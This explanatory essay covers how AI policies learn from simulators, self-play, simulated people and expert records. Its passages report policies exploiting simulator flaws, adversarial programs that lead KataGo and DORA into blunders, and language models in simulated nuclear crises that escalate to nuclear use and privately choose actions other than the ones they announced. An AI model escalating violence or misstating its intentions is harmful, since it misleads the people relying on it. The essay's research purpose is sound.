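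The length of the horizon has the largest effect on the limit. With γ = 0.9, or about 10 steps, the same ε of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.9 on a scale of 10, which is 9% instead of 99%. Errors in the rewards do less harm. The version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) has a separate term for them, and misjudging every reward by 0.01 adds at most 1 point in the 100-point case.

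*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the classical limit is higher than necessary. The classical limit adds a new error at every step, so the total misplaced probability can exceed 1. The corrected formula gives about 4.7 instead of 5 for the smaller ε, and about 50 instead of 99 for the larger one.

Lobel and Parr show that the corrected formula can't be improved by giving an example that reaches it exactly. In the safe version of a very simple world, a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and is worth 100. In the dangerous version, the policy has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no further reward, so it is worth only about 50. A simulator that leaves out a 1% chance per step of permanent ruin can therefore make a policy look twice as good as it is, which is the main error to worry about when losses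 are irreversible.

Developers usually want to find the best policy, not just evaluate one they already have. This doubles the possible loss, because the simulator may overestimate the policy that scores highest in simulation and underestimate the one that would have been best in reality.

All these limits describe the worst case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the lemma by adding up the one-step errors along the paths that the policy follows. Errors in situations the policy never reaches do no harm, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. A simulator may therefore be good even when its guarantee is empty. But training favours whatever earns a high reward in the simulator, including situations where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour. Planners that search a learned model have the same problem.

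### Training in many versions of the world

Robotics researchers rarely know the exact friction of a table or weight of a tool. Domain randomisation addresses this by training a single policy in many versions of the simulator. The researchers choose a plausible range for each quantity they are unsure about, and the program draws new values from those ranges at the start of every practice run. The policy therefore can't earn much reward by relying on one particular value of the friction. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world should resemble another version of the simulator.

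OpenAI's robot hand was an early success. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the randomisation, so that the simulated environments became harder and more varied as training went on. The policies that had a memory showed signs of learning while in use. Such a policy can observe how the cube responds to the first few movements and adjust the later ones, so it doesn't have to settle for a cautious compromise between all the environments it has practised in.

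The same approach could help with some rare decisions. A government could look for an epidemic response that does tolerably well across a thousand models with different transmission rates, instead of the best response to a single model. But randomisation protects a policy only from errors in the assumptions that somebody thought to vary. Timothy B. Lee's objection about rockets, that a simulator will omit the failures nobody has anticipated, also applies here.

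Some physical processes are also too complicated for a simulator to match under any settings. In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) give the example of hammering in a nail. Modelling a hard impact between objects that deform is still an open problem, and they say no choice of parameters reproduces what really happens.

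Adding detail to the simulator doesn't always help either. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites an earlier finding that simulated robots learned to take shortcuts through space that a real robot could not cross. It also cites work suggesting that cruder simulators can produce policies that navigate better in real buildings, perhaps because these simulators have fewer accidental details for a policy to exploit.

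*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the field, still calls the gap a very complex problem. Some companies are more confident. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) claims that robots can now learn complex manipulation tasks with no real-world training data and then work for hours on physical hardware. It also claims that tests in the company's simulator predict which policies will do better on real robots and where they will fail.

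These are World Labs' claims about its own product, and "no real-world training data" needs some qualification. To build each simulation, the company first records the real robot, its sensors, the objects, the surroundings and demonstrations of the task. The policy may never have practised in the real world, but the simulator depends on detailed observations of the situation in which the robot will work, and nobody can make such observations of the next pandemic in advance.

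### Learning how to explore

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, found that a simulator can teach a robot how to explore even when the simulator's best policy fails in reality. Rough movements are often enough to collect useful data about a task that may require exact movements to solve. For example, a robot that can't push a puck to the right place may still manage to hit it, and every hit provides information about how the real puck slides.

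Their theoretical example works like a combination lock. The simulator is accurate until the last step, where it is wrong about which action is rewarded. The policy that is best in the simulator takes a different route and never gets near that step. A robot that follows this policy and occasionally tries something at random will almost never discover the mistake. If the lock has 20 steps and the robot chooses between two actions at random at each step, it will get the first 19 right about once in 524,000 attempts. A policy that has learned in the simulator to reach as many different situations as possible gets to the last step much sooner, because the simulator is accurate up to that point.

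Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that exploring in this way can reduce the number of real attempts from one that grows exponentially with the length of the task to one that grows as a power of it. The proof requires the simulator to be fairly accurate already. The power is the 16th, so doubling the length of the task multiplies the guaranteed number of attempts by 65,536. A method called "efficient" in this field can therefore still require a great many trials, although the guaranteed number is an upper limit and a real robot may need far fewer.

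They also tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to push a puck from the middle of a surface to its edge. They trained 15 exploratory policies for 20 million steps in a simulator, varying the friction and adding noise to the observations. The usual method, which takes the best simulated policy and continues training it on the real robot, failed in all six runs. Exploring with the 15 policies led to success in all six of its runs. If the two methods were equally good and the runs independent, six successes in twelve runs would all come from the same method only about once in 460 times.

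Yin and colleagues transfer something else from the simulator, its estimate of how promising each situation is. A hammer raised above a nail is more promising than one lying on the table, and this ranking can be right even if the simulator is wrong about how the nail sinks into the board. When the real robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the reward

r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

in which r is the ordinary reward and V̂ the value learned in the simulator. The robot therefore gets feedback as soon as it makes progress, and only has to optimise its movements a few steps ahead. Over so few steps, the errors that the simulation lemma adds up have little time to grow. In five real tasks where direct transfer failed, including hammering and inserting a part, this method needed up to ten times fewer real samples than other ways of continuing the training.

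Paul Christiano had similarly suggested that, on long tasks, a system could learn from predictions of its own later judgement before the final result was known. The robots provide some evidence that this can work, but the quick feedback is only as good as the ranking behind it. If an epidemic model wrongly ranked early school closures above late ones, its quick and regular feedback would encourage a government to close schools too early.

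### Staying close to what has worked in reality

Another approach learns a policy from real data, then improves it in a simulator. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate demonstrations on a real robot hand. They then trained it further in a simulator built from scans of the real scene, but restricted it to actions that the imitating policy could already produce, apart from small corrections. The simulator training could therefore change how often the robot used each action but could hardly introduce new ones.

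They explain the restriction with a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. A barrier stands in the way, but the simulator leaves it out. Without the restriction, the policy learns to go straight to the bulb, so the real arm would hit the barrier. Domain randomisation couldn't have prevented this, because varying friction or weight doesn't add a barrier to the simulator. The demonstrations all go round the barrier, so a policy restricted to similar actions avoids it too.

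Across eight real tasks, such as pouring a ball and picking up a credit card, average success rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best competing method. Success at picking up the credit card rose from 10% to 80%. Policies trained without restrictions did well in the simulator but badly on the robot. In a ball-pushing task, one such policy struck the table hard and trapped the ball by exploiting the simulator's faulty treatment of contact.

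The title's "without Real-World Experience" refers only to the improvement stage, since the method depends on earlier demonstrations. Yu and colleagues tested this dependence by varying the demonstrations for a task that involved pinching a cube. They compared two sets of 110 examples, one with 40 additional successful grasps and the other with 40 examples of someone missing, dropping or disturbing the cube and then recovering. The policies trained to imitate each set performed equally well at first, but after practice in the simulator, the one trained with the additional successful grasps succeeded 40% of the time and the one trained with the recoveries succeeded 100% of the time.

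Records of mistakes can therefore be more useful than more records of success, if they also show the recovery. This is encouraging for institutions that record their failures honestly, but a hospital or an army may have very few failures to record and may not have survived the worst of them.

The simulator could not supply a skill that was missing from the demonstrations. After practice in simulation, a policy trained to grasp bottles raised its real-world success rate at picking up a carrot from 22% to 67%, because it had already learned a suitable pinch from gripping bottles by the neck. A policy trained to grasp cups had not learned such a pinch and failed. This limit would matter a great deal for a decision without precedent, where the best response may be something nobody has done.

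### Simulated experience as reading material

Newer AI models can use simulated experience without further training. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a wheeled robot with two arms and asked it to press a lift button. The model looked at camera images and wrote programs that moved the robot. The trials did not change the model, and each began in a fresh session. The researchers varied only the files it could consult.

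In a real lift lobby, the robot took 740 seconds on average with no extra files. It took 348 seconds with simulator files describing its body and cameras, and 371 seconds with a record of one successful simulated attempt. That attempt was in a different lobby and involved an up button, while the real task involved a down button. In two of the three trials that used the record, the robot first moved left, apparently because of the earlier attempt, and then had to go back right.

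The evidence is weak, since each average comes from three trials of one task on one robot, and the unaided trials took anywhere from about 430 to 980 seconds. But all six trials with material from the simulator were faster than all three without it, which would happen only about one time in 84 if the material made no difference. The robot succeeded in every trial, so the experiment measured speed, not whether simulation lets a robot do something it otherwise couldn't. For a trial to count as a success, an operator only had to see the gripper touch the button, because the button was stiff and its light unreliable.

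A larger set of trials inside the simulator compared different ways of recording experience. Trials without any record averaged 1,025 seconds. Providing the model's own written summary of a successful attempt reduced the average to 878 seconds, and adding images with matching records of every command and position reduced it to 321. With three trials for each condition, He and colleagues found no stable benefit from the summaries alone. This fits Tom Reed's complaint that most written material about a job is commentary and omits the steps somebody took to do it.

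### Why robots are a favourable case

In all these experiments, the simulator's builders knew most of the relevant physical laws before they collected any data. They might get the friction wrong or model collisions badly, but they didn't have to discover gravity. Even driving is harder to simulate, because the simulator must predict what other road users will do as well as how cars move. In an epidemic, a war or a merger, people's behaviour accounts for much more of the result.

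Real outcomes also came quickly, and failures had only minor consequences. A robot that drops a cube can try again a few seconds later, and even the slowest attempt to press the lift button took less than 17 minutes. The methods that used real practice to correct a bad simulator could not have worked otherwise. Wagenmaker's robot had to hit the real puck many times, and the robots that learned to hammer had to practise on real nails.

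Quick steps also make the simulator's accuracy easier to check. With an ε of 0.001, which gave the useful guarantee of about 5 points in 100, the simulator can leave out an event only if it happens in at most 0.05% of steps. By the rule of three, ruling out a more frequent event with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 real steps without one. The puck-pushing robot chose a movement eight times a second, so it could complete 6,000 steps in twelve and a half minutes. A government that reviewed its epidemic measures once a week would need about 115 years. Both would need longer in practice, because the lemma requires this accuracy in every kind of situation, including those that have not yet arisen.

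## Practising against simulated people and opponents

Enemy commanders, competitors and voters react to what a decision-maker does, so anyone practising a war plan or a merger needs to simulate people as well as physics. Researchers have built these simulated people from copies of the learning system itself, from records of human behaviour, and from language models that imitate particular individuals.

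### Why self-play works in chess and Go

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself. The copies improve as the system does, so they remain challenging opponents, and it can play millions of games without waiting for a person. The rules of chess and Go are exact and complete, so a program that follows them simulates the game perfectly, without small errors that add up over many moves.

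The remaining risk is that a real opponent will play differently from the copies. This matters less than one might expect in a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose that the players use strategies x and y, which may include random choices, and that u(x, y) is the first player's average score. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind

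max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

The left side is the highest average score the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows x in advance. The right side is the lowest average score the second player can hold the first player to. Strategies that achieve these scores form an equilibrium, where neither player would gain by switching alone. If the game gives both sides equal chances, a player with an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

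In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with each shape equally likely. Someone who does this wins, loses and draws equally often against a beginner, a champion or a person who always plays rock. They don't exploit the person who always plays rock, but they don't need to know anything about their opponent. Equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so it does no harm if two separately trained programs have found different ones.

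Rare, high-stakes decisions are seldom two-player zero-sum games. Both sides in a war would usually prefer to avoid a nuclear exchange, and a merger can benefit both companies. With three or more players, the guarantee fails even if the total score is fixed, because two players can join forces against another.

### Two groups that can't work together

Shared interests create a further problem. Suppose two allied armies must each take the northern or the southern road, without communicating, and their attack succeeds only if they choose the same one. Each scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the partner goes north with probability p, going north scores p on average and going south scores 1 − p. A system that trains with copies of itself and starts with p slightly above ½ will learn to go north more often. Its copies then do the same, which raises the average score for going north,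 until p reaches 1. If p starts slightly below ½, the system ends up always going south.

Both groups score the maximum when they play among themselves, but an army from the northern group paired with one from the southern group scores 0 every time. More self-play can't correct this, because neither group can improve its score that way and self-play doesn't show which road a human ally would take. Tossing a coin is the only strategy that averages at least ½ with every partner. If a campaign requires five such choices to match, and each group settled each choice independently at random, armies from the two groups have a 1 in 32 chance of agreeing on all five.

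Diplomacy is a board game full of choices like this. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

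If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with 10 centres scores 51% if the other six have 4 each. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. One neural network estimated how good each position was for each player, and another proposed plausible orders. On every turn the program calculated an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders and adjusted both networks towards the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the second network might never propose a good one. The program therefore also tried small local changes to orders that already looked promising.

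DORA was first tested in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where von Neumann's guarantee applies. Top human players could practise against it as often as they liked before the official games, but DORA still averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

One program then played against six copies of another in the seven-player game. SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, represented human-like play.

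| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored less than an equal share among human-like players, and SearchBot scored almost nothing among copies of DORA. The last two rows most closely resemble the example of the northern and southern roads. The two programs in those rows came from the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training, but each did badly when the other was in the majority. This fits the explanation that the two training runs settled on different conventions, though the scores alone don't show which ones.

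### What human games added

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a program to imitate more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further by self-play. The versions before and after self-play both beat popular programs that followed hand-written rules. But self-play made the program stronger only among other self-play programs, and weaker among programs that imitated people.

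The DORA experiments also included a program that started from human games and, throughout training, considered only orders proposed by a program that imitated people. When it played with six copies of SearchBot, it scored 36.3%, compared with DORA's 11.0%. With six copies of DORA, it scored only 3.2%, so it had learned to play well with human-like partners but not with every kind of partner.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this attachment to human habits into the learning itself. Their program, Diplodocus, assumed that each player was trying to maximise

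u(π) − λD(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy and u(π) is its expected score. The policy τ comes from imitating human games, and D measures how far π departs from it. The number λ determines how much a departure costs. For a single choice, the best compromise gives each action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose that people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unfamiliar one 10% of the time, but the unfamiliar one scores 0.1 more on average. With λ = 1 the formula predicts the unfamiliar move 11% of the time, with λ = 0.1 it predicts 23%, and with λ = 0.01 it predicts more than 99.9%. Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of values of λ and used a low one itself. It could therefore expect roughly human behaviour from them while choosing stronger moves than most people would.

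The researchers tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each program played 50 games, each against six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and a program trained to exploit the imitation policy averaged 23%. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

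Each of these averages has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the 14-point gap between the better Diplodocus and DORA is unlikely to be luck, but the 4-point gap between the better Diplodocus and the program that exploited the imitation policy could easily be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus plays better than the best people. Three experts judged the moves without knowing which program had made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and all three chose a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

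Records of human play had to influence the whole of training, not only the start. A program that began with a policy learned from people and then trained by ordinary self-play gradually drifted away from human play. It scored only 15% against a mixed population of programs, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%.

Cicero, a third program from the same research group at Meta, could negotiate in English. Self-play alone would almost certainly not have produced English, since any code shared by two copies would have worked just as well. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), used records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included conversations, totalling nearly 13 million messages. At each stage Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, chose its own orders and the ones to seek from a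 partner, and used a language model to write a message consistent with those orders. Filters then removed many messages that were nonsensical or would have damaged its position.

Cicero joined an online league anonymously for 40 games. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence that a system can practise against simulated people and then succeed with real ones. However, the games were short, with five-minute negotiation rounds, and players couldn't see each other's usernames. Cicero considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, and didn't model how a broken promise might affect a relationship later, which would be a serious omission in a real alliance.

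The programs in these experiments learned much of their tactical skill through self-play. They used the human games mainly to learn how partners were likely to behave, which made practice against copies of themselves useful preparation for playing with people. This reduced the need for real trials, but only because the website had 125,000 records of people playing the same game under the same rules. Governments don't have that many records of similar wars.

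### Weaknesses that copies never find

Even in Go, which has two players and no cooperation, self-play doesn't fully deliver the guarantee. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays far better than any person. They were not good at Go, but they led KataGo into unusual positions in which it made serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training.

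Von Neumann's theorem concerns exact equilibrium strategies. A program that learns by self-play only approximates such a strategy, and the approximation is most reliable in positions like those from its own games. Errors in other positions do no harm while its opponent is a copy of itself that doesn't play into them. But a real opponent influences which positions arise, and can lead the program into positions where it makes these errors.

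DORA had the same weakness. It had beaten top human players in the two-player version of Diplomacy, but a program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of their games. A general who does well against ordinary opponents therefore has little evidence of how they would do against an enemy who deliberately looks for flaws. The attackers in both cases could practise against the program itself, which a real enemy might be unable to do, but in Go they also beat programs they had never practised against.

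Developers can use the same method to search for flaws before anyone relies on a system, but they may not be able to repair the ones they find. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo, one of which replaced its type of neural network with another. A defended program could stop losing to the original attacker, but all three defences remained vulnerable to related attacks.

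### Language models as simulated people

Most rare decisions have no record comparable to Diplomacy's archive of human games. Language models might help, because they have learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people. A researcher can describe a person to a model and ask how that person would answer a question or respond to a policy. A digital twin is a more detailed simulation, built from a particular person's own answers.

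Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later so the researchers could estimate how consistently people repeat their own answers and choices. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 for its main simulations.

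Simulations based only on age, race, politics and similar facts matched 60.4% of a person's answers on the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and lives. This was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, which matched 59.3%. Simulations that used the interview and the answers to other survey questions matched 72.8%. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers.

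Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this last figure. The best simulations then score 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. The well-known original results from 2024 scored 85% on this measure. A better guide is how much the personal information improves on the most common answer. The interviews and surveys together added more than 13 percentage points.

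The extra information didn't help with the economic games, which included dividing money with a stranger and deciding whether to contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were wrong by an average of 0.29, and those based only on demographic facts by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated people also chose options closer to the one that would earn them the most money than real people did. This is worrying for simulating a merger or a school closure, where people's choices have real consequences.

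In the five experiments, the simulations ranked the effects well by size, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, but exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who trusted a simulated effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. Five experiments are also too few to show that simulations would rank effects correctly elsewhere.

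A larger study of digital twins, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), was more discouraging. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they represented, and were only modestly more accurate than the same language model's answers without the personal information. A correlation of 0.20 means that a simple prediction from the twins' answers would account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. A model can still match most survey answers by predicting what people usually say, even if it predicts the differences between individuals poorly.

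Later results are also mixed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes 2,058 American respondents whose digital twins matched about 72% of their answers, or 88% of the rate at which the respondents repeated their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. It also points out that predicting withheld answers doesn't establish how many real people a researcher could do without. *Synthetic Personalities* cites evidence that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it behave less like people. If so, models could become worse at simulating citizens as they become more useful to talk to.

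Predicting groups may be easier than predicting individuals, and a government usually cares more about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic facts. On questions withheld from training, but drawn from families of surveys the system had already seen, it assigned about 4.5% of answers to the wrong options, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model. On new questions, the system misplaced 4.7%, while two general-purpose Claude models misplaced only 3.7% and 3.3%.

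These figures count against a strong form of Reed's claim that customers' preferences don't exist as data until people act on them, because the simulations predicted many answers that researchers had withheld. But most of the questions concerned attitudes that people probably held before anyone asked. Reed's argument is more plausible for preferences that people form while they use a product or live under a rule. The poor results in games with real money also suggest that interviews are an incomplete guide to what people will do.

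A fairer test would ask simulated parents how they would respond to a new kind of school closure, then compare their answers with what real parents did in the first week and the third month. The real parents would also be watching their neighbours, and simulations that predict each person's survey answers separately provide little evidence about how reactions would spread.

### Simulated nuclear crises

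Language models can also play presidents and generals. Payne (2026) describes two earlier experiments of this kind in *AI Arms and Influence*. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly influenced by the scenario's wording.

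Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and didn't tell the opponent.

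Every game included nuclear threats or displays. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession or surrender. When one side took a nuclear step, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. In two of the games with a deadline, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 made a more drastic move than Gemini had predicted. The deadlines came with different stories, so the experiment can't entirely separate the effects of time pressure and scenario. The results do suggest that a policy trained only against GPT-5.2 without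 a deadline would have been badly prepared to face it with one.

Diplodocus and Cicero had to succeed against real people, and Park's simulations had to match real answers. Payne had no similar test for his simulated nuclear crises. He instead compared the models' reasoning with theories of strategy, including Thomas Schelling's idea that appearing irrational can be an advantage, and found both agreements and conflicts. The agreements are weak evidence that the models behave like leaders, since the models have probably learned from books about these theories. Payne thinks such simulations will be useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

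Historical cases can show that a simulation is very inaccurate. Suppose there have been five comparable crises, none of which led to the use of nuclear weapons. If the true chance of use were 64% in each, all five would pass without it only about 0.6% of the time. Real crises may have been milder than Payne's scenarios, but the models still seem to use nuclear weapons too often. A researcher could adjust them to use the weapons less often, but five crises without nuclear use are compatible, at the 95% level, with any chance up to 45% per crisis. The researcher couldn't tell from that record whether the adjusted model should use nuclear weapons in one crisis out of three or one out of three thousand, and running more simulated games would not help.

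## Copying experts who have faced the decision

Some people have handled a real epidemic, war or merger and left records of what they did. A program that learned to copy them might benefit from their experience without any trials of its own. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the program on examples that each pair a situation with the action the expert took. The program learns to predict the expert's action from the situation, but its training includes no information about whether that action was a good one.

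### How one slip leads to another

A policy's actions affect the situations it meets next. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. If the program drifts to one side, the view of the road won't match any of its examples, and it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

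Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let T be the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's average error rate, meaning how often it would choose differently from the expert in the situations the expert met. The chance of at least one mistake is at most εT, and a mistake can't cost more than T in total. The policy's expected extra cost is therefore at most

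εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this limit is 100, the largest possible loss, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If the risk of a mistake is 1% at every step and one mistake spoils everything that follows, the expected loss is about 37. The expected loss reaches 100 only if the policy makes all its mistakes at the start. A policy that always gets the first step wrong, and would copy the expert perfectly on the other 99, has an average error of only 1%, but it never reaches the situations it can handle. A program that had learned everything about managing an epidemic except when to declare one would have this problem.

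### Asking the expert for corrections

An expert who is still available can supply the missing examples. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) method. A policy learned from the expert's records starts to act, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The program then trains again on the old and new examples together. After enough rounds, the examples include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

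The extra cost is then at most about uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it meets itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct a mistake almost at once, u is about 1. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is about 1 instead of 100, ignoring the constant.

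But u can be as large as T. If the wrong action does irreversible damage, even the expert can't recover from it, and the limit goes back to 100. DAgger therefore helps least with irreversible mistakes, which are the most important ones to avoid in a war or an epidemic.

The policy also needs a setting where its mistakes do no harm. Ross and colleagues used a racing game and Super Mario Bros. A government would have to let the policy manage a simulated epidemic and ask a former health minister to correct it, so the results would depend on the simulator. The minister would also be correcting decisions in situations she had never faced, and her corrections might be little better than anyone else's.

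### When a long task is no harder to copy

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can suit long tasks, although many researchers had for years taken the εT² limit to mean that it couldn't. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, both have been in the same situations, so the expert's records cover the moment of the first mistake. If only 2% of complete cases contain any departure from the expert, the policy can lose at most 2% of the total reward, whether a case has ten steps or ten thousand.

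For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the loss is at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) ÷ n

where n is the number of complete records, R is the largest possible total reward and M is the number of policies the program chooses between. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, but the result depends on several conditions.

The program must train with the logarithmic loss, a common method that penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The expert's policy must be among those it can choose. The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the reward lost can grow in proportion to T. The policy must use much the same rule throughout, because a separate rule for every step would make M grow enormously with the length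 of the task.

Even when all these conditions hold, the formula requires far more records than exist for most rare decisions. With a million candidate policies, it requires about 1,400 complete records to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of no more than 10% of the total reward. This is an upper limit, so a program may need fewer in practice, but no government has records of 1,400 comparable epidemics. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the limit on the loss generally shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so halving it can require four times as many.

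Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer episodes did not make the copies noticeably worse. Longer sequences did make the copies worse at closing brackets in the right order, a task where the expert's policy had to be more complex for longer sequences. Planning a war is probably more like closing brackets than walking, because a longer campaign requires more than repeating the same movement.

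*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gave the copy the same type of neural network as the expert, so an exact copy was possible. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners that could observe less than the expert they were copying, and found that cloning became considerably worse as tasks grew longer. The paper suggests that the main cause is often that the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, rather than that it has too few examples.

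A severe shortage of demonstrations can still be harmful. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined robots that carry out several movements before they look again. Compounding errors significantly affected the best number of movements between looks only when the robots had as few as 100 demonstrations, and above 200, further demonstrations made only a modest difference. Even 100 demonstrations, the smallest set in the experiment, would be a very large archive for wars or pandemics.

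Errors can also grow much faster than T² when actions are a matter of degree, such as how far to turn a wheel. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can double with every step in the worst case, even if the policy copies the expert closely on the expert's own path. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that errors needn't grow this fast in a stable system, where small disturbances die out. An uncontrolled epidemic isn't stable. If infections double every three days, a policy that copies the right measures a week late will face about five times as many cases as the expert did.

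*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses learning from experts who make mistakes, which it models as random actions that occasionally replace the expert's own. The learner tries to do as well as the expert would without these errors. If 10% of the actions are random and a task has 100 steps, only about one complete record in 38,000 contains no random action. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, because error-free records become so rare as tasks get longer, the number of records a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows the error rate.

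If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the square of the length. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, language models trained this way did much better than models trained by cloning when the expert was unreliable, and about as well when it was reliable. The method requires an expert who can answer questions, so historical records alone aren't enough, and the experts who made them may be dead.

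### What the records leave out

Experts often act on information that is missing from the records of their decisions. Suppose a health minister closes schools whenever a confidential report warns that hospitals are about to fill up. This happens half the time, and her decision is always right. If the archive contains the closures but not the reports, a program can learn only that she closes schools half the time. If it copies that frequency, it will make the right decision in half of all cases, however many records it has. Even unlimited corrections from her wouldn't help, because they would also depend on reports the program can't read.

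Missing information can also make a program learn a false rule. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the wind affects both a compass reading and the expert's steering. A program that can't observe the wind may learn to steer by the compass, which works only while the wind affects both in the same way.

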